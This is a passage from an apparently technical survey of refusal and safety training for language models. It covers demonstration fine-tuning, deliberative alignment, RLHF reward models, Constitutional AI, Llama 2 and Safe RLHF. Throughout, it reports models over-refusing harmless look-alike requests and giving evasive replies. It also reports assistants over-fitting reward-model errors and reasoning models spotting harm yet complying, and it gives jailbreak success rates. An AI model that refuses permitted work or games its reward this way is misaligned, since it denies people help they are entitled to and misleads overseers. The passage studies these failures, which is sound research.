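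In a refusal, most of those tokens come at the start. Once an answer begins with "I can't help", even a model without refusal training would probably continue it sensibly. Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the first token largely determines whether a model refuses, and they limit their own analysis to that token. This may be why a few hundred demonstrations can change a model so much. The model has already read many refusals, so training mainly has to teach it when to start one.

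Fine-tuning on demonstrations never shows the model a bad answer marked as bad. Probabilities must add up to one, so making the demonstrated token more likely makes the others less likely as a group. But if the demonstration starts with "I", the loss doesn't distinguish between "Sure", which might begin a phishing email, and "Sorry", which would begin a good refusal, because the demonstration used neither. Careful answers have the same problem. A reply about paracetamol that gives a dangerous dose may differ from the right one by a single token in 150, and the loss gives that token no extra weight. Askell and colleagues describe preference learning as teaching a model what not to do as well as what to do.

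Nor does a demonstration indicate which feature of the request called for the refusal. Lu and colleagues analysed how this makes refusals spread. When training raises the probability of refusing a request x, the probability of refusing another request x′ changes by roughly

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how strongly an update for one request affects the model's output on the other. They computed K for 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. It was high between toxic prompts and look-alikes, and it stayed high throughout training. In other words, the model kept learning to refuse without learning to separate the two groups. In one small model, even a request to describe how a hurricane forms had a refusal probability of about 10% during the early and middle part of training. That figure comes from a single prompt, but the mechanism is a plausible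 reason for B to rise along with H.

### Where the answers come from

People can write demonstrations that follow a policy no existing model follows well, and their answers don't reproduce another model's tendencies. But expert writing is slow and expensive, and two writers may disagree about what to refuse. Meta started the safety training of its Llama 2 models with a few thousand human-written demonstrations.

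A stronger model can write thousands of answers in an afternoon, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did for Bianchi and colleagues. The model trained on those answers picks up the stronger model's judgement and phrasing, including its mistakes. Sometimes this happens by accident. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, inherited some of ChatGPT's refusals. They also tested Guanaco, which was trained on conversations from the Open Assistant project that seem to include some refusals. Guanaco gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 of 50 for a model trained on Alpaca alone. But it often warned that something might be illegal and then suggested how to do it.

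The model can also supply its own demonstrations, if the developer first gives it a prompt that makes it behave well. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model criticises and revises its own harmful answers, and the revised answers become the demonstrations. Context distillation is a more direct version of the same idea. Askell and colleagues introduced it with the loss

L(θ) = D_KL( P₀(X | C) ‖ P_θ(X) ).

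C is the prompt, P₀ is the original model, and P_θ is the model in training, which doesn't get the prompt. X is text from a large general corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero only when they match.

A single choice between refusing and complying shows the difference from ordinary demonstrations. Suppose the prompted model refuses a request 90% of the time. If the model in training refuses it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. The divergence falls to zero at 90% and rises to 0.14 at 99%, so the loss also penalizes refusing more often than the prompted model did. If the target were a fixed refusal, as in ordinary demonstrations, the loss would keep falling until the refusal rate reached 100%.

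Developers can get a similar effect without storing all these probabilities. They sample answers from the prompted model, delete the prompt, and run ordinary SFT on what remains. Averaged over many samples, the SFT loss equals the divergence plus a constant, so both have the same optimum. Developers can also discard bad answers before training, which can make the trained model better than the prompted one.

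Askell and colleagues found that distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many tests and reduced toxic text by a similar amount. People who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence of a small loss. Distillation also beat simple fine-tuning on the text of the prompt, but much of that advantage disappeared when both models were then given a short prompt. The distilled prompt contained no refusals, so these results support the technique in general but provide little evidence about H. A distilled safety prompt would presumably also pass on its side effects, such as the extra needless refusals that came with the claude.ai prompt.

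### Demonstrations that reason about a policy

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives a demonstration room to include the reason for a refusal. OpenAI used that room in the method it introduced with its o1 model, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes as follows:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
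2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt, give the model a request, and record its reasoning and answer.
3. Remove the policy from the recorded example.
4. Filter the examples and run SFT on the rest.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of context distillation in which the prompt is a policy. The recorded reasoning refers to the policy, so the model learns the rules along with the refusals. Nobody has to write answers by hand. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask how to take payments for a website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, recognizes that the user wants help with wrongdoing, and refuses.

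The method is attractive because it could address the spillover that Lu and colleagues describe. An ordinary demonstration pairs the phishing request with a refusal and leaves the model to infer why. A reasoned demonstration can include the explanation that the email would trick someone into giving up a password. That reason doesn't apply to a question about weeds, though the model still has to learn to apply it correctly.

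OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training, because o1 also differed from those models in many other ways. The announcement gives results only for the complete procedure, so it doesn't show how much the demonstrations and reinforcement learning each contributed.

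Experiments with SFT alone are better evidence about the demonstrations. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, had several copies of an open model write the reasoning together. One copy worked out what the user might want, including any harmful aims. Others took turns correcting the reasoning against five written policies, and a last one removed repetition and anything that broke the policies. Another model rated the reasoning's faithfulness to the policies at 4.27 out of 5, against 3.85 for reasoning that a single copy wrote in one go. After SFT, models trained on the two kinds of demonstration were similarly safe, but those trained on the single-copy version over-refused considerably more. The reasoned demonstrations also produced safer models than ordinary safe answers to the same prompts did.

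*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* also reports that training on direct refusals makes models rely on superficial shortcuts, and that reasoning built around guidelines generalises better to unfamiliar attacks. Who writes the reasoning also matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains weaker models on reasoning from stronger ones, and finds that larger teachers are safer on the training requests. However, the reasoning may not need to be long. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which simple reasoning led to comparable safety. Simple reasoning would also make the data cheaper to produce and the finished model faster.

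### What a good refusal contains

Poor refusals in the training data reappear in the model. Bianchi and colleagues examined MPT-7b-chat, whose training mixture included HH-RLHF, a set of Anthropic dialogues intended for training reward models. Anthropic had warned developers not to train assistants on this data. In many of the dialogues, the assistant pretends not to understand a harmful question, and MPT-7b-chat often did the same. Its answers to malicious instructions also scored as somewhat more harmful than those of a LLaMA model trained with 500 proper refusals.

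A better refusal is honest about what it declines and why, and offers something the person could legitimately want. For the phishing request, the model could answer, "I won't write an email to trick someone out of their bank password. If you're worried about an older relative falling for one, I can list the warning signs." The wording should also vary between demonstrations. If a thousand of them start with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model", the model may learn that opening more thoroughly than the reasons for refusing.

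Sometimes the best answer to a risky request is a partial one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests for the same electrical details about setting off a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to either comply or refuse, fully answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Because its training had focused on the user's apparent intention, a change of tone was enough to get the information.

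OpenAI's alternative, used for GPT-5, is to judge the answer instead of the request. The SFT stage works as in deliberative alignment, but the instructions used to generate the demonstrations offer three options. The model can answer directly when the request is harmless, give high-level guidance without operational detail when the subject is restricted, or refuse with a short reason and a constructive alternative when no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

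OpenAI also had to change its written policy. Its earlier rule on illegal behaviour depended on whether the user seemed to be asking for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user says outright that they want to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

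Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour with the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A useful alternative counts as help, so a refusal can score well on h. Some invented values show what the formula encourages. A fully harmful answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal with a good alternative might earn 0.5. But a very helpful answer that goes slightly too far, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6, earns 0.54. The product is therefore a trade-off and not a strict limit, and how well it works depends on how harshly the safety score treats borderline answers.

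Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained one; the two were meant to differ only in their safety training. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, sampled four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intention is unclear. The two were about equally safe overall on harmless and malicious prompts, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among answers graded safe, the safe-completion model's were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts, and scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones, on a scale of 1 to 4.

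That last gain is less impressive than it sounds because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark, so adding a sensible alternative raises the score almost automatically. Alternatives are more useful to people whose requests only look malicious than to real fraudsters, and Yuan and colleagues say their classifier put some arguably dual-use prompts in the malicious group.

The human ratings are stronger evidence. Three to five reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion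 model.

The remaining failures were also milder. In a test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled pair showed the same trend. Since OpenAI changed both the demonstrations and the reward, the experiment can't separate the effect of SFT from that of reinforcement learning.

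Some methods aim to improve refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, tries to make refusals more explanatory and constructive. The difference matters when testers compare scores, because partial answers lower H even when they do no more harm than a flat refusal.

### How many demonstrations are enough

In the standard early study, Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 refusal demonstrations to 20,000 ordinary examples and trained the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures. The tests included 100 malicious instructions, 178 requests for hateful text, 100 harmful questions and 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from an early version of XSTest. Two automatic tools scored the answers for harm, and two of the researchers compared samples by hand.

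Harmfulness started to fall with only 100 demonstrations. It fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the training data, and the pattern was similar in all three models. General ability barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% with no demonstrations and 77.1% with 2,000.

The more demonstrations the researchers added, the more often the model refused harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. At 2,000 demonstrations, it mishandled more than half of the 50 it was tested on. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, but the trend is clear. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few harmless questions of this type with helpful answers. On these figures, going from 1,000 to 2,000 demonstrations improved safety only a little and increased over-refusal considerably.

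The wording of the demonstrations mattered as well as their number. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I…?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models trained on instructions did. A few hundred examples are therefore enough only if they resemble the requests the model will receive. The tests included no jailbreaks, and the researchers expected skilled attackers to get past their models. One of the two automatic tools used to judge responses was OpenAI's moderation system, which may have favoured models trained on answers from OpenAI. The other tended to rate helpful answers as harmful, although a version retrained on helpful examples gave the same pattern of results.

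Lu and colleagues repeated this fine-tuning on newer base models, using 1,000 demonstrations with refusals generated by GPT-4o. They measured safety on 938 harmful prompts and over-refusal on several sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | XSTest look-alikes refused | OR-Bench look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 27% | 28% |
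| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 34% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 21% | 41% |

The two larger models support the original finding that a thousand demonstrations are enough to make a model refuse most plain harmful requests, but also make it refuse many harmless ones. The smallest model did much worse on safety with the same data. Bianchi and colleagues had left open whether the number of demonstrations needed depends on model size. This result suggests that it can, although the smallest model also had one fewer pass through the data.

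Small sets also work for reasoning models. Kumarage and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 4,500 reasoned safety demonstrations and a similar number of ordinary examples. Safe answers rose from 76% to 96% on held-out prompts from the same source, and from 31% to 86% on unsafe requests from real conversations. Over-refusal worsened, with refusals of XSTest look-alikes rising from 1.2% to 8.2%, but this is still far below the rates in the table above. Differences in the starting models and the ordinary data may explain part of the gap with the table.

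Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, used only 1,000 examples. An earlier version, *STAR-1* (2025), explains how they made the data. They sorted harmful instructions into eight categories, attached a written policy to each, and gave DeepSeek-R1, a strong open reasoning model, about 41,000 combinations of instruction, category and policy. GPT-4o then scored the results, and they kept the best thousand. Training on these improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and reduced reasoning ability by an average of 1.1%. Because they generated about 41 candidates for every example they kept, the small final set reduces the work of training but not of generating data.

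Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, compared small and large training sets directly. They observed that some reasoning models identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then comply anyway. To find such cases, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it was about to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal was often high during the reasoning and fell sharply just before the answer. They ranked 40,000 training examples by the size of this drop and kept the 700 with the largest drops.

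They trained two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, one with 8 billion weights and one with 7 billion. In each cell, the 8B model comes first.

| Training examples | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, disguised requests | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| 700, largest drop | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |
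| 5,600, chosen by a judge model | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| 21,000, chosen by keywords | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 700 examples, and training on this small set also lowered MMLU-Pro scores the least. The baselines didn't include 700 examples chosen at random, so it is unclear how much the selection method helped. The comparison also didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a rise in B could have gone unnoticed. Yin and colleagues describe the small set's results as comparable to the full set's, which is fair relative to the untrained models. But the remaining gap is large for someone worried about jailbreaks, since the 7B model failed on disguised requests six times as often after training on 700 examples as after training on all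 40,000.

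## Reinforcement learning from preference comparisons

Demonstrations give the model only answers to imitate, while a preference pair also includes an answer labelled as worse. Labelling a pair can also take less skill than writing an answer. Someone who couldn't write a careful reply about paracetamol may still notice that one of two replies gives a dangerous dose.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in four steps:

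1. Sample two or more answers to each request.
2. Have people, or another model, choose the better one.
3. Train a reward model that predicts these choices by giving every answer a score.
4. Train the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

Developers usually train the model with SFT or context distillation first. Step 4 can only reinforce answers the model already gives occasionally, so a model that never writes a good refusal won't learn to write one this way.

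### Turning comparisons into a score

To make a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the part that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that an annotator will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose a refusal of the phishing request scores 1.2 and a finished phishing email scores −0.3. The difference is 1.5, which implies an 82% chance that the annotator prefers the refusal. Scores of 11.2 and 9.7 would imply the same 82%, so a score alone can't show whether an answer is acceptable.

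The loss for one pair is

loss = − log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

The loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the refusal and 1.70 if the annotator chose the email. In the second case, training makes a much larger correction to the gap between the two scores.

### Training against the score

In the last step, the assistant answers requests and the reward model scores the answers. Training maximises the average of

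r(x, y) − β D_KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where x is the request, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is its starting version. The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the same divergence as context distillation, and β sets its size. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected, lowers it for those that scored worse, and limits how much a single update can change.

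The exact optimum of this objective is easy to write down for a choice between one refusal and one compliant answer:

odds of refusal after = odds before × e^((r_refuse − r_comply)/β).

For the phishing request, the score gap is 1.5. With β = 0.5, this gap multiplies the odds of refusal by 20, so a model that refused half the time would refuse 95% of the time.

The same formula shows how a tiny error in the reward model can cause over-refusal. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal of the weeds question 0.1 above a helpful answer, and the language model initially refuses that question 1% of the time. At the optimum, the language model would refuse it 2.7% of the time with β = 0.1, 60% with β = 0.02 and more than 99% with β = 0.01. A gap of 0.1 means a predicted probability of only 52.5% that the refusal is preferred, so a developer checking the reward model's accuracy could easily miss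 the error.

In practice, training stops well before this optimum, but the penalties used are also small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used β = 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. With a penalty that weak, the accuracy of the reward model and the length of training largely determine the assistant's final behavior.

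### Anthropic's first RLHF assistants

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to models with about 52 billion parameters and choose between two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the worse one. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 on helpfulness but only 2,000 on harmlessness.

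The labels were noisy, partly because the team let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The two kinds of data also conflicted. The team trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, each with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on harmlessness comparisons has presumably learned to prefer the more cautious answer, which is usually the wrong choice when someone wants help with a harmless task such as gardening.

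Large reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned both, and were less sensitive than small models to the proportions. Raising the weight on harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

Many of the early assistants were evasive. They gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because refusing is easier to learn than helping. A model can score very well on harmlessness by recognising a suspicious request and replying "I can't answer that", while scoring well on helpfulness takes many different skills. The scores measured during training fit this explanation, since harmlessness scores climbed to the top of the range found in the comparison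 data while helpfulness scores stayed well inside theirs.

The way the team collected the data made the problem worse, because each conversation continued from the more harmful answer. After the first turn, the data contained few good responses to harmful requests, so the assistant could learn what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful refusal looks like. The team would have preferred a model that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of ordinary prompts during reinforcement learning, and they advised other developers to have annotators continue from the better answer.

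They also measured over-optimisation, which is when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving. They split the comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against only one. At first, the two reward models gave the assistant similar scores. After about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training scored it noticeably higher than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to fit that model's errors.

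This check can't detect errors that the two reward models share. In one test item, the reward models strongly favoured a confident but subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work over an honest "I don't know". They could similarly favour a fluent reply that gives the wrong daily limit for paracetamol, and training would then make such replies more common.

To counter over-optimisation, the team collected new comparisons of the latest assistant's answers about once a week and retrained. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the assistant whose data included these newer comparisons. The test covered only helpfulness, and the weekly data contained no harmlessness comparisons.

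### Constitutional AI

Later in 2022, Anthropic tried replacing the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote two sets of 16 principles about avoiding harm, one for each stage of the method.

The first stage produced demonstrations. The team started with 42,496 provocative prompts written by people and generated another 140,335 with a language model. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, then criticised and revised its answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores of large models. The team then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions and on helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

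In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. Another model compared them using a principle and indicated which was less harmful. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train the reward model. The rest was ordinary RLHF. People still supplied the principles, many of the prompts and all the helpfulness labels.

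The labels were probabilities, such as 70% for answer A, which worked much better than all-or-nothing choices. When the judging model reasoned step by step first, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% helped, possibly because large gaps between scores move the assistant further from its starting point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% pushes two scores 4.6 apart, while a label of 60% pushes them only 0.4 apart.

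Crowdworkers then compared 24 versions of the models in conversation, making 10,274 judgements on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and they were almost never evasive. The model trained only on revisions, the first stage, was more harmful and less helpful than the one trained on human harmlessness labels.

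The comparison with human feedback was somewhat uneven. The team asked the crowdworkers who judged the final models to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The people who supplied the older harmlessness labels had no such instruction, and their choices probably rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage of AI feedback may therefore come from better instructions, which could have improved human labels too.

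Crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings of the human-feedback assistant fell late in training, even though its answers scored as less and less harmful on an automatic measure. Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive. With too much training, the AI-feedback assistants instead became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance to most answers to provocative prompts, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and is much quicker than collecting new labels.

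### Llama 2

Meta's *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed public accounts of safety training for a widely used model. The team stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. From then on they relied on preference comparisons, and collected more than 1.4 million across helpfulness and safety.

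Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. On safety prompts, they also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Annotators preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one in only 18% of the safety pairs. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs and unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

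Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so that neither had to balance the two goals. The safety model's rankings matched those of annotators on 94.3% of safety pairs where the annotators considered one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3% where they saw almost no difference. The model would probably choose reliably between a phishing email and a refusal, but might do little better than chance between two careful answers about paracetamol.

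During training, the assistant's reward was the safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test, that threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it caught were unsafe. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore fairly often receive the helpfulness score.

For most of the project, Meta used rejection sampling, a simpler method than PPO. The largest model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored highest. Meta added PPO only for the last version, with β set to 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

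Meta also used context distillation on harmful prompts, with instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". This greatly improved bad answers but made some good ones vague and full of generic warnings, so the team kept a distilled answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early SFT version of the assistant wrote a plea from a traveller who had supposedly been robbed. The final version refused. To test the effect of safety data more generally, Touvron and colleagues kept about 0.9 million helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. More safety data greatly improved the average safety score and removed many of the worst answers, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. They trained the six models with their SFT recipe,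 although they present the experiment as a test of the RLHF stage, so the results are better evidence about safety data in general than about reinforcement learning.

The helpfulness score stayed steady as the team added safety data, but false refusals increased. They rose both on ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 harmless prompts that the team had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. With all the safety data, the false refusal rate was only about 0.05% on the ordinary prompts but much higher on the others. The score was an average over ordinary prompts, so it could miss a problem that mostly affected a small group of unusual ones.

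### A separate limit on harm

Adding a helpfulness score to a safety score requires deciding how much each should count, and the right weight can change during training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the fixed weight with a limit on harm. They trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm, then maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold.

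Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a threshold at zero means nothing without further information. Annotators therefore also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The loss trains the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Training then maximizes reward − λ × cost. The weight λ grows when the average cost is over the limit and shrinks when it is under, so training puts more emphasis on helpfulness once the assistant is safe enough. Suppose a phishing email has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −2. With λ = 0.1, the email scores 1.7 and the refusal 0.7. Once λ passes 0.3, the refusal scores higher.

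Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B and wrote new attacks before the second and third. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original. For comparison, the team tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and GPT-4 judged even the moderate ones worse than the adjustable weight.

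Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when the team asked for a single overall preference. With separate questions, someone comparing a well-written phishing email with a curt refusal no longer has to weigh the quality of the writing against the harm.

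A limit on the average cost allows many very safe answers to offset a few dangerous ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this weakness. One replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model. When both answers in a pair are harmless, a model trained on comparisons must give one of them a higher cost, and the paper shows safe answers that the original cost model rated as unsafe. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF should reduce this problem, since two harmless answers can both have costs below zero. The paper proposes replacing the cost model with a classifier trained on individually labelled answers. Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the cost signal and found it much less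 effective at reducing harm than their cost model. The results may differ because one classifier was better than the other.

### Rewards from written rules

Reward models learn a safety policy indirectly, from annotators' attempts to apply it. If the instructions leave something out, annotators fill the gap with their own assumptions. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favoured answers that referred people in distress to a US suicide hotline, which would not help users in other regions.

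*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more serious failure at OpenAI. The team trained a reward model on human ratings of answers to both harmful and harmless prompts, then ran PPO. The resulting assistant was perfectly safe on their test but refused every harmless prompt in it.

The cause was an imbalance in the comparisons. Annotators had rated refusals highly on harmful prompts, but the data included a low-rated refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts. Refusals therefore appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training set. To fix this, the team added a low-rated refusal for every harmless prompt.

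Their alternative was to put the policy into the reward directly. They broke it down into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with the request". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The total reward is

r_total = r_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The team chose the weights w by generating four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and requiring better answers to outscore worse ones by at least 1. If a phishing email starts with a helpfulness score of 2.0 and a refusal with 0.5, rule scores of −3 and +1 would change the totals to −1.0 and 1.5. On a harmless prompt the rules work the other way, and a refusal loses points.

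People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions. Fitting the weights took minutes on a laptop, so changing the policy required new rules but not another round of annotation. However, the grader had to be a strong model. The largest judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%.

Mu and colleagues compared an assistant with no safety training, one that learned from the corrected human ratings, and one that used the rules. Human evaluators checked whether the assistants refused harmless prompts. Llama Guard 2, a judge model from Meta, checked the answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

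| Safety training | Unsafe answers to unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 1.9% |
| Human ratings | 1.2% | 15.3% |
| Written rules | 4.8% | 3.0% |

The paper combines safety and usefulness into a single score, weighted equally, and the rules score higher. An operator for whom each harmful answer has serious consequences might still choose the assistant trained on human ratings, because it gave about a quarter as many unsafe answers. For a general-purpose assistant that receives mostly harmless requests, a fivefold reduction in false refusals probably matters more.

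The method works best when the policy's requirements are easy to check. A rule can test whether an answer about paracetamol includes a daily limit, but a grader needs the correct figure to confirm that the limit is right.

### Graders that read the policy

By 2025, graders could judge an answer against a whole policy, so developers no longer had to divide the policy into dozens of small statements. OpenAI used such a grader in the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. In safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues used a reward that gives little credit for a flat refusal. This addresses the cause of over-refusal that Anthropic identified in 2022, which was that "I can't answer that" was close to the best available answer to any suspicious request.

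A cruder reward can still produce an assistant that refuses far too much. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3 that had already been modified to remove its refusals. They trained it using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a rule that checked whether answers were harmful. The harmless training data came either from Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions, or from harmful training prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to be harmless. For example, the phishing request might become a request for a friendly email to an old man about his bank account.

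| Training | Harmful requests answered | Everyday requests refused | Hard look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| With Alpaca data | 0.3% | 6.7% | 98.5% |
| With rewritten prompts | 9.7% | 4.4% | 57.1% |

The harmful requests come from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and the harmless requests that look dangerous come from the hard subset of OR-Bench. After training with Alpaca data, the assistant treated everyday requests almost as it had before but refused nearly every harmless request that looked dangerous. Llama 2 showed the same pattern in 2023. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have counted a refusal worded differently as compliance, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

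The KL penalty did not prevent this, perhaps because it measures only how much the model's answers have changed on the requests used in training. If those requests are all plainly harmful or plainly ordinary, the model can change how it answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones without increasing the penalty. The rewritten prompts put some of these look-alikes into the training data, where a needless refusal could affect both the reward and the penalty.

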